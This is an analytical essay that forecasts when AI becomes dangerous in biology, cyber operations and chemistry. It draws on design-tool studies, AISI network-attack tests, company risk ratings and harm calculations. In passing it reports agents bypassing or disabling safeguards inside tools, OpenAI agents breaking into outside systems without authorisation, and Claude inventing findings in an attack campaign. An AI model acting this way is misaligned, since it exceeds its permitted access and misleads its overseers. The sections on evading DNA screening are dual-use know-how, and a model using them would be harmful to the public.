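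Many biological design tools are hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI companies, explains that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical outputs. Most people who can do all this already know a good deal of biology.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, notes that building many of these design tools takes only modest computing power and open datasets. Export controls on advanced chips, which can slow the development of a frontier chatbot, may therefore do little to slow these tools. Many are also open source, and nobody can recall a tool once others have downloaded it. An open-source tool's capability becomes available to outsiders almost as soon as it exists, although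 few of them can use it.

| | Chatbots and general agents | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mainly text and code | Protein sequences, genomes and molecular structures |
| Typical user | Anyone | Researchers trained in biology and computing |
| Developers | A few companies at the frontier | Universities and companies in dozens of countries |
| Computing needed | Very large at the frontier | Often modest |
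| Release | Strongest models usually behind a company's online service | Often open source |
| Main concern | More people able to cause harm | Worse harm from people with the skill to cause it |

### Two crossing dates in biology

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool" and the distinction between the risks of these tools and those of chatbots. Chatbots make existing knowledge easier to use, so they mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm. The main risk from design tools is an increase in the worst harm a skilled user could cause, because the tools might one day produce a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative at the time.

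An invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose ten people have the skill to cause an outbreak of a given size. Chatbots raise that number to 100, and design tools make the worst outbreak a user can cause ten times larger. If we measure potential harm as the number of people multiplied by the worst outbreak each could cause, it starts at 10 units, and either technology alone raises it to 100. With both, the total is 190 if only the original ten people can operate the design tools, and 1,000 if all 100 can.

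Biology has two dates when AI crosses a threshold of hazardous capability. T_novice is the date when a chatbot first gives untrained people meaningful help with a known weapon. T_design is the date when a biological design tool first lets experts make something substantially worse than they otherwise could. Either could come first, and the earlier one is the first biological crossing.

Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, suggests that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a different policy response. Both could be right, since the most immediate risk may not be the greatest.

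Virology tests and laboratory trials with novices are evidence about T_novice, but for T_design a forecaster would do better to watch what share of a tool's designs work, how complex they are and how far they differ from anything in nature. The share that work can rise quickly without any chatbot benchmark showing it. For proteins designed to bind to a target, a bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks puts the success rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and about half in 2025. This brings such projects within reach of a small laboratory, because a team needs to test far fewer designs for each success.

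A design tool may also cross a threshold without any announcement. The AI companies' thresholds for novel weapons apply to their own models, and a university group that publishes a protein model has usually made no similar commitment, so outsiders have to judge for themselves. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue for assessing these tools from published research and specialist interviews, as a feasible alternative to testing each one directly. This approach can cover many tools, but the assessments can only be as current as the literature.

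Better design could increase the number of attempted biological attacks as well as their severity. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. More predictable weapons might appeal to states that have so far seen little use for biological weapons.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

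In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes how the team used a natural phage, ΦX174, as a template, generated thousands of candidate genomes and narrowed them down to nearly 300. The team built 285 of these, and 16 (5.6%) produced viable phages, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

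Some of the new phages outcompeted the natural one, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. A comparable mixture of natural phages could not kill these bacteria, according to CAS, an organisation that indexes scientific research. The experiment was therefore a medical success as well as a demonstration of what the tools can design.

The team posted a preprint on 17 September 2025, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 6 August 2026. The preprint date, nearly eleven months earlier, is the better one for dating the capability, while the publication date is useful for judging how well the evidence has held up.

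It is less clear how much the AI contributed to the achievement. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but objected that the researchers had not compared their models with explicit baselines. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how many viable phages a simpler method would have produced from the same template. The designs were also less original than "new viruses" suggests. According to the War on the Rocks article, the only designs that survived were at least 92% identical to an existing virus.

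### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a requested sequence resembles one known to be dangerous. Sandbrink warned in 2023 that design tools would undermine these checks, because the tools could produce harmful proteins with unfamiliar sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that the problem was real. According to Zakaria's summary, AI-generated sequences could preserve a harmful protein's structure while getting past the screening software DNA companies used.

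The researchers' findings led to better detection methods. The Frontier Model Forum says recent tests indicate that upgraded software can catch some redesigned sequences, including some that a customer has split into fragments, but that screening will have to keep changing as design tools improve. A redesigned protein may also keep its structure and still not work, and Sandbrink thought it unclear how hard it would be to preserve the original function.

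This result affects the chance that an attempt succeeds after the design stage, because DNA screening is one of the few points at which someone might notice and stop an attack. It does not establish T_design, since the proteins imitated known dangers and were not shown to be worse. Unlike a crossing date, the effect on an attempt's chances is partly reversible, because defenders can update their software, though they also have to use it. In a commentary published alongside the phage paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for the law to require screening, which companies still do voluntarily.

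### An index of risky tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the broadest attempt to find out which tools are dangerous. Zakaria reports that their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025, began with 1,131 tools from 76 countries, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts the number of tools at 1,107. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

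The researchers then selected 57 state-of-the-art tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and scored each for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case follow-up |
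| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

At least eight of the 13 Red tools (over 60%) are open source. Some can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, an ability that vaccine designers also need.

The researchers deliberately chose the most advanced biological tools, so their results don't show that a quarter of all such tools are dangerous. They based the ratings on what the tools appear able to do, and Zakaria lists deeper testing of the priority tools as an urgent next step. A Red rating is therefore more like a precautionary declaration than a finding that a tool has crossed a threshold. On that reading, outsiders had reason for precaution by September 2025, a few months after OpenAI and Anthropic first took precautions over chatbots.

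The index was also a snapshot of a field that changes quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now developing the Risk Index Observatory, a public website that will track new tools continuously and give governments early warnings. If it works as planned, it could provide a regular record of when tools with particular capabilities appear, which T_design currently lacks.

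### Data, laboratories and human disease

The phage experiment was much easier than designing a virus that harms people would be. The researchers needed a small virus that would reproduce in one kind of bacterium, and they could see in a dish whether it did. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Marc Güell, a synthetic biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, says the phage has more than ten proteins and a genome of thousands of bases.

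A rough calculation shows why rapid improvement in designing single proteins need not carry over to whole genomes. If a phage had ten parts and each worked independently 75% of the time, the whole phage would work 5.6% of the time, the same rate as in the experiment. With 30 such parts, the success rate would fall to about 0.02%, or one design in roughly 5,600. The parts of a real genome aren't independent, and a design that stays close to a natural template will do better than this. CAS also places the bottleneck in building and testing designs, and expects it to grow with the length of the genome.

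Causing disease in people adds further difficulties. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a US National Academies consensus report from April 2025, found that AI biological models had limited ability to model and predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection causes disease. The phage preprint, which appeared five months later, did not remove this limitation because the work did not require predicting what a phage would do inside a human body. More recent progress looks gradual. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026* describes "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools since its winter edition.

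The shortage of data may be the most lasting obstacle. Natural genomes are plentiful, but a model needs more than genomes to learn why one virus spreads easily and another does not. Evo's developers also left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, so that the model would not generate threatening ones. This is a useful precaution, but other developers might not take it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may restore part of what a developer has filtered out.

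Several biologists think the concern is exaggerated. Jordi García Ojalvo, a professor of systems biology at Pompeu Fabra, considers the phage work significant but thinks it poses less risk than ordinary language models. He points out that thousands of generated genomes yielded only 16 viable phages and that researchers had to test their designs one by one. He expects the success rate to improve but is unsure whether it will make a qualitative leap, because the data for training genome models will remain limited. He compares the method with reprogramming adult cells into stem cells, which remains inefficient 14 years after it won a Nobel Prize.

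His argument is strong against the idea that an amateur could download a model and obtain a working virus, but it is less reassuring about well-funded laboratories. At a success rate of 5.6%, a team would need to build about 18 designs on average for each viable phage, and an academic group built 285. The difficulty of testing a human virus may protect us more than the low success rate does. Success would be much harder to recognise than with a phage, because a dish of cells cannot show whether a virus would spread from person to person.

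The War on the Rocks article describes a more dismissive view, held by, among others, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have experience in both AI and synthetic virus design. They think virus design is so difficult that AI adds nothing beyond what the best human experts can do, and that even states would struggle to assemble enough of those experts. The article's author replies that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and could let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But the author agrees that the tools cannot invent a virus unlike any known one, and that a trained technician would still have to turn the design into a living virus. Tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so this requirement rules out most of the public but does not make an attack impossible.

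Frosst, Hooker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on chatbots and biological tools and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk. They found that many of the studies were speculative or used weak methods. Their review predates the phage preprint and the Microsoft study, so its conclusion about the tools is out of date, but its criticism of the evidence still applies. Nobody has publicly shown that a design tool enabled an expert to make a more dangerous pathogen, and an experiment to test this would itself be dangerous.

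Forecasts for design tools are mostly qualitative. The War on the Rocks author expects success rates for designed viruses to rise soon, by analogy with other fields, and automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s. García Ojalvo's doubts about data suggest much slower progress. Success rates for single proteins support the faster forecast and the difficulty of predicting disease supports the slower one, so a forecaster should give T_design a wide range.

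### Are the two timelines merging?

Sandbrink expected chatbots and design tools to converge. A language model might let people operate design tools in ordinary language, help them turn designs into physical organisms, or eventually produce better designs than the specialised tools. There is now some evidence for the first. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents for RAND and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. The researchers recommend testing next whether agents can produce good designs, a much harder task than starting the software.

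AI companies are also connecting the two kinds of system themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a plugin that links general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This spares legitimate researchers much of the tedious work, but it could do the same for someone who intends harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports experimental evidence that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

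The forum also expects that agents might reconstruct parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or help non-experts build small tools of their own. If so, restricting access to a design tool would delay its spread less than its developer intended.

OpenAI's biology models show how far the distinction between specialized and general-purpose models has already blurred. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented the first of them in April as purpose-built for the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as GPT-5.5 with some additional training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and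 who can use it.

On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of questions right and refused 9.4%, while GPT-6 Astra got 63.3% right and refused 29.2%. The two have identical weights, so the difference is weak evidence about what the underlying model knows. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High, not Critical, for biology and chemistry, and the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons. Organisations must show a legitimate purpose and adequate controls before OpenAI gives them access to it.

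The 30 October release therefore marks a change in access. GPT-6 Astra had the same underlying ability when OpenAI released it on 3 September, even if it refused more often. A forecaster who recorded 30 October as a new crossing of the biological capability threshold would count the same model twice.

GPT-Rosalind-6 also did better than its predecessor on all three of OpenAI's tests of useful scientific work. Scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in analysing genomic data, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks set by practising scientists. The older model had extra training in biology, so general progress seems to have mattered more than specialisation. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI ran the tests itself and may have included more biology in GPT-6 Astra's original training.

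None of this shows that general models can replace tools such as Evo. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) does, though, include tests of predicting what proteins do, which is closer to a design tool's work than answering questions. OpenAI has also begun to test whether its models can invent new methods for computational biology, and it calls this test exploratory. According to Turner, the test scores the accuracy of a method's predictions separately from the method's novelty, on problems such as protein stability and gene regulation.

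So far, the timelines are merging mainly in how people use the tools. Let T_operate be the date when an agent can run design tools well enough for a novice to obtain expert-quality designs. Novices could benefit from the most dangerous designs only once both the tools and the agents were good enough:

T_combined ≥ max(T_design, T_operate)

People using the agent would also need the laboratory skill to make what it had designed, or someone to make it for them. The combined danger could therefore arrive well after the first biological crossing, which happens at the earlier of T_novice and T_design. But if general agents learned to build powerful design tools, T_design would depend much more on progress in general-purpose models, and chatbot forecasts would be a better guide to it than they are now.

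## When AI became dangerous in cyber operations

The record for cyber operations is clearer than the one for biology, but a forecaster could still choose any of five dates for the crossing:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work | A real attack under human direction |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3 Codex as High | Precaution |
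| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a 32-step simulated attack | A test on an undefended network |
| September 2026 | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra Critical | Benchmarks and attacks on hardened software |
| November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical | Hundreds of new flaws in widely used software |

### From an espionage campaign to a Critical rating

Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results. The campaign is good evidence that AI could already save skilled attackers a lot of work, but these attackers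 were stealing information and already knew how to run such an operation.

February is probably too early a date for autonomous attacks, because OpenAI's decision was precautionary and GPT-5.3 Codex never completed the simulated network attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built that simulation. A model has to explore a corporate network and take full control of it, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

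AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the first network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. A model can therefore become considerably more dangerous without a change of name. GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts, one more than Anterola and colleagues took from OpenAI's system card. The extra success would raise the lower end of GPT-5.5's confidence interval from below 5% to about 7%, which would put it above a 5% threshold.

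Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused any work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, alongside its precautionary statement about the model in August. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, and the model found and used two others that were previously unknown.

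The most recent declaration concerns GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few approved customers on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the total was more than five times the number of Linux exploits in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The search cost $1.2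 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If that paid for all 948 exploits, each cost about $1,300.

The November rating should not count as another crossing, since Astra had already reached the same level. It does reflect some real progress, because GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse them. Refusals therefore don't fully explain the difference between the two models.

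### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone. Each task is a narrow exercise in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, and its length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

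AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

annual growth = 2^(12/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

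At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of at least eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. But six tasks are a small sample, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so the test can no longer measure where these models begin to fail.

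AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The February estimate looks fairly robust, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

None of these figures gives a crossing date, because no company defines its threshold by task length. But they do show how much the date depends on the definition. If one forecaster thinks a dangerous attack requires tasks twice as long as another does, their dates differ by only 4.7 months on the February trend. A factor of eight would move the date by little more than a year.

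The speed of progress also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can develop exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in AI's ability to discover flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AI therefore probably became useful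 to attackers for finding flaws before April, while its ability to turn a flaw into a working attack improved suddenly.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks AI models' cyberattack skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company trying only to improve a model's programming might therefore cross a cyber threshold, so delaying the crossing would be hard without also slowing general progress.

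### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI's test networks are small and vulnerable, and the model starts with access to them. The networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The omission could make a large difference. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that someone would notice and remove the intruder. The intruder would then get through all of them undetected only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The 5% figure is hypothetical, and a model with reason to be careful might set off fewer alarms.

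Starting inside the network has the opposite effect, because it leaves out a stage where AI may help attackers most. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, asked experts to convert benchmark scores into changes in the chance, speed and reach of attacks. The largest improvements were in getting into a network and running malicious code there. The human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and language models made the estimates for the others.

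OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system fill part of the gap, but a bank or power company also has staff who watch its network and respond to intruders. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response to its simulations. So April is a reasonable date for autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks and September for finding new ways into hardened software, but there is no public date for a complete attack on a well-defended organisation. AI agents have also attacked real systems, as OpenAI's own agents broke into systems outside the company without authorisation in the summer of 2026.

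### Small percentages of $500 billion

Even a modest increase in ordinary cybercrime can cause enormous losses. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global security spending. The total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but most victims never report to it.

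Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and that this adds 10% more attempts, which succeed 60% of the time:

added harm = 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

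Over all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion, a rise of about 14%. The researchers compare it with $1 billion a year, a figure they borrow from the Californian law. A far smaller rise would be enough to pass that mark:

| Yearly cost of cybercrime without the model | Rise that adds $1 billion | Added harm from public access |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | $13.6 billion |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | $67.9 billion |
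| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $135.8 billion |

The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year therefore holds across the whole interval. The larger figures are much less reliable, because the researchers chose the inputs as illustrations. The 60% success rate comes from AISI's undefended network. When they instead multiply estimates for the separate stages of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. But they count only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

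The calculation is also a poor way to find when AI crossed the threshold. Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. A model that never finished AISI's simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion under the same calculation. By this measure, AI passed $1 billion a year well before April 2026, and the large improvement in autonomous attacks raised the total by only about a third.

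### A billion dollars a year or all at once

California's legal definition of a catastrophe requires $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues say that losses passing $1 billion a year do not mean that any one attack meets this definition. The annual total could consist of 100,000 successful phishing attacks that cost $10,000 each. Those losses are serious, but they are spread across many people and many months, and each victim can usually recover.

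The model's inputs imply that AI adds $67.9 billion of expected harm a year but only about a 0.3% annual chance of a catastrophe. Only attacks on critical infrastructure ($3 billion each) and on a whole country ($10 billion each) cause more than $1 billion at a time in the model. AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year in these two categories combined, or one in roughly 380 years.

The 0.3% figure is not a usable forecast. The researchers assumed that AI would give little help to the most capable attackers, and they adjusted the ten categories to total $500 billion. Taken literally, the starting figures would mean about seven attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each, even without the model, which is far more than the public record shows. A forecaster who wants an annual probability of catastrophe has to estimate the rare, very large attacks separately.

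### Why no catastrophe has followed

As of early December 2026, no publicly known cyberattack using AI appears to have killed 50 people or caused $1 billion of damage. But a few months without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability of catastrophe had been 10% since February, the chance of seeing none in ten months would be 92%. Even with an annual probability of 50%, it would be 56%. This weakens the argument of some sceptics, reported by Epoch AI, that the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 was a reason to doubt the alarm about Mythos Preview.

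Restricted access is part of the explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted partners in a programme called Glasswing, and OpenAI limits its most capable cyber models to approved customers. The public version of Astra has safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse 8.5%, and an attacker can try more than once, although repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice.

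Vetting probably works best against the least capable criminals. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, it removes 99.9% of the added harm from low-skilled attackers but only 91% from the most sophisticated, who can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting can also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that limits on OpenAI's defensive programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

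So far, defenders have had the best models first. Once they find and fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who installs the update. Shao reports a Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to help protect infrastructure such as power and water systems.

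This advantage depends on how quickly people fix their software. By 5 November OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to CNA, and Mozilla had begun to release updates for Firefox. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and many organisations install updates late. Epoch AI expects that successful attacks would increase sharply if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, unless people fixed flaws much faster.

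Most attackers also have little reason to cause a catastrophe. Fraud, extortion and data theft make up about $410 billion of the $500 billion in Anterola and colleagues' baseline. Someone who demands a ransom needs a victim who can still pay, and a criminal who blacked out a country would attract far more attention from police and armed forces than the money was worth. States mostly spy, and they risk retaliation if they do more. Better AI might make all these attackers more productive without making them want mass destruction.

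The NotPetya worm, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017 and caused damage commonly estimated at $10 billion. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI might help people build similar worms. It concludes that the main obstacle is obtaining a rare kind of exploit that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive remote control and works on widely used software.

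The Linux exploits from GPT-6 Cyber do not meet this description, because they require the attacker to already have ordinary access to the machine. OpenAI also reported a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code remotely. That is closer to what a worm needs, though nobody has publicly shown that an exploit for it could spread by itself.

Killing many people with a cyberattack is harder still. Cyberattacks very rarely cause even one confirmed death. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to one patient's death, which was unusual enough to make international news. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would probably have to disable something people need to survive, such as electricity, for days.

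In a July 2026 report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack on the American grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. This is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest cyberattack on a grid so far, which was therefore equivalent to about 250,000 people losing power for less than seven hours. To cause an outage that large, an AI that could break into one power company would still have to break into many others at once, and then stop their engineers from restoring power.

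## Chemical and nuclear hazards

Chemical and nuclear weapons can kill many people directly, yet forecasters rarely expect either to be the first domain in which AI poses a catastrophic risk. Grey and Segerie have sections on the misuse of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but none on chemical or nuclear weapons. The usual reasons are that chemical attacks kill too few people and that a nuclear weapon requires material a chatbot cannot supply. The nuclear argument is strong, but the chemical one depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and developers have done little testing that could confirm it.

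### The 40,000 molecules

If listing possible poisons were enough to cross a hazardous-capability threshold, AI would have crossed it in chemistry in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The organisers of a Swiss conference on weapons threats had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how drug-discovery software could be misused. To find out, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues had their model, MegaSyn, which normally proposes new medicines and avoids toxic ones, look for toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than one of the deadliest nerve agents. The researchers published a commentary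 on the experiment in March 2022.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Even a toxic molecule might be impractical to make, unstable in storage or hard to spread. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal describes a "huge gap" between predicting a useful structure and making and characterising it. The difficulty is greater for a new chemical, because nobody knows how it behaves or how to handle it safely.

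An attacker would also gain little from using a new molecule. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden et al., 2022), written mostly by staff at Spiez Laboratory, which co-organised the conference, called the experiment a wake-up call but pointed out that it would be easier to make the traditional agents, which chemists already know how to do. A new molecule gives no legal protection either, since the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Its main advantage might be that it is harder to detect, because many sensors compare what they find with a library of known substances.

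The 2021 experiment is therefore a poor choice of crossing date, although it is an early example of a specialised tool gaining a hazardous ability without any progress towards AGI.

### How many people a chemical attack can kill

A chemical agent harms only the people exposed to it, so an attacker must make and spread more of it to kill more people. A contagious disease spreads from person to person. If each patient infects 1.5 others, 100 initial infections grow to a total of about 17,100 after ten more rounds of transmission. If AI made chemical attacks ten times as likely to succeed, expected deaths would rise about tenfold, but the largest attacks would not necessarily become any larger.

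The historical record also suggests a limit to how many people a chemical attack could kill. In the First World War, armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed roughly 90,000 people over four years. Later agents are far more toxic, but the deadliest chemical attack on a civilian area, Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, killed up to 5,000 people. Iraq also had an air force and a state weapons programme, which a small group using a chatbot would lack.

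Whether an attack counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition:

| Definition | Chemical attack | Radiological attack | Nuclear explosion in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Plausible for a small group | Plausible, mainly through contamination | Yes |
| OpenAI: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Plausible for a state | Unlikely | Yes |
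| Expert surveys: more than 100,000 deaths | Very unlikely in one attack | Very unlikely | Plausible, since estimates for Hiroshima reach 140,000 |

Chemical weapons matter little when forecasting events that kill 100,000 people, but they do matter under California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a much lower casualty threshold. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, long before AI could have helped.

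An industrial accident can kill more people than a typical chemical attack. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Causing a similar leak by hacking a factory would require more skill in cyber operations than in chemistry, so that danger should be dated by AI's cyber capabilities.

### Why chemistry has no date of its own

OpenAI and Anthropic based their 2025 declarations mainly on biological tests, so they could have missed a model that could help a novice make a chemical weapon but not yet a biological one. The chemical capability could plausibly come first, because terrorist groups have had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones.

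Chemical and biological hazards are often grouped together. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first global AI safety summit, covers biological and chemical attacks in one section. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that research on dual use, meaning work that can serve both good and harmful ends, has focused far more on biology than on chemistry.

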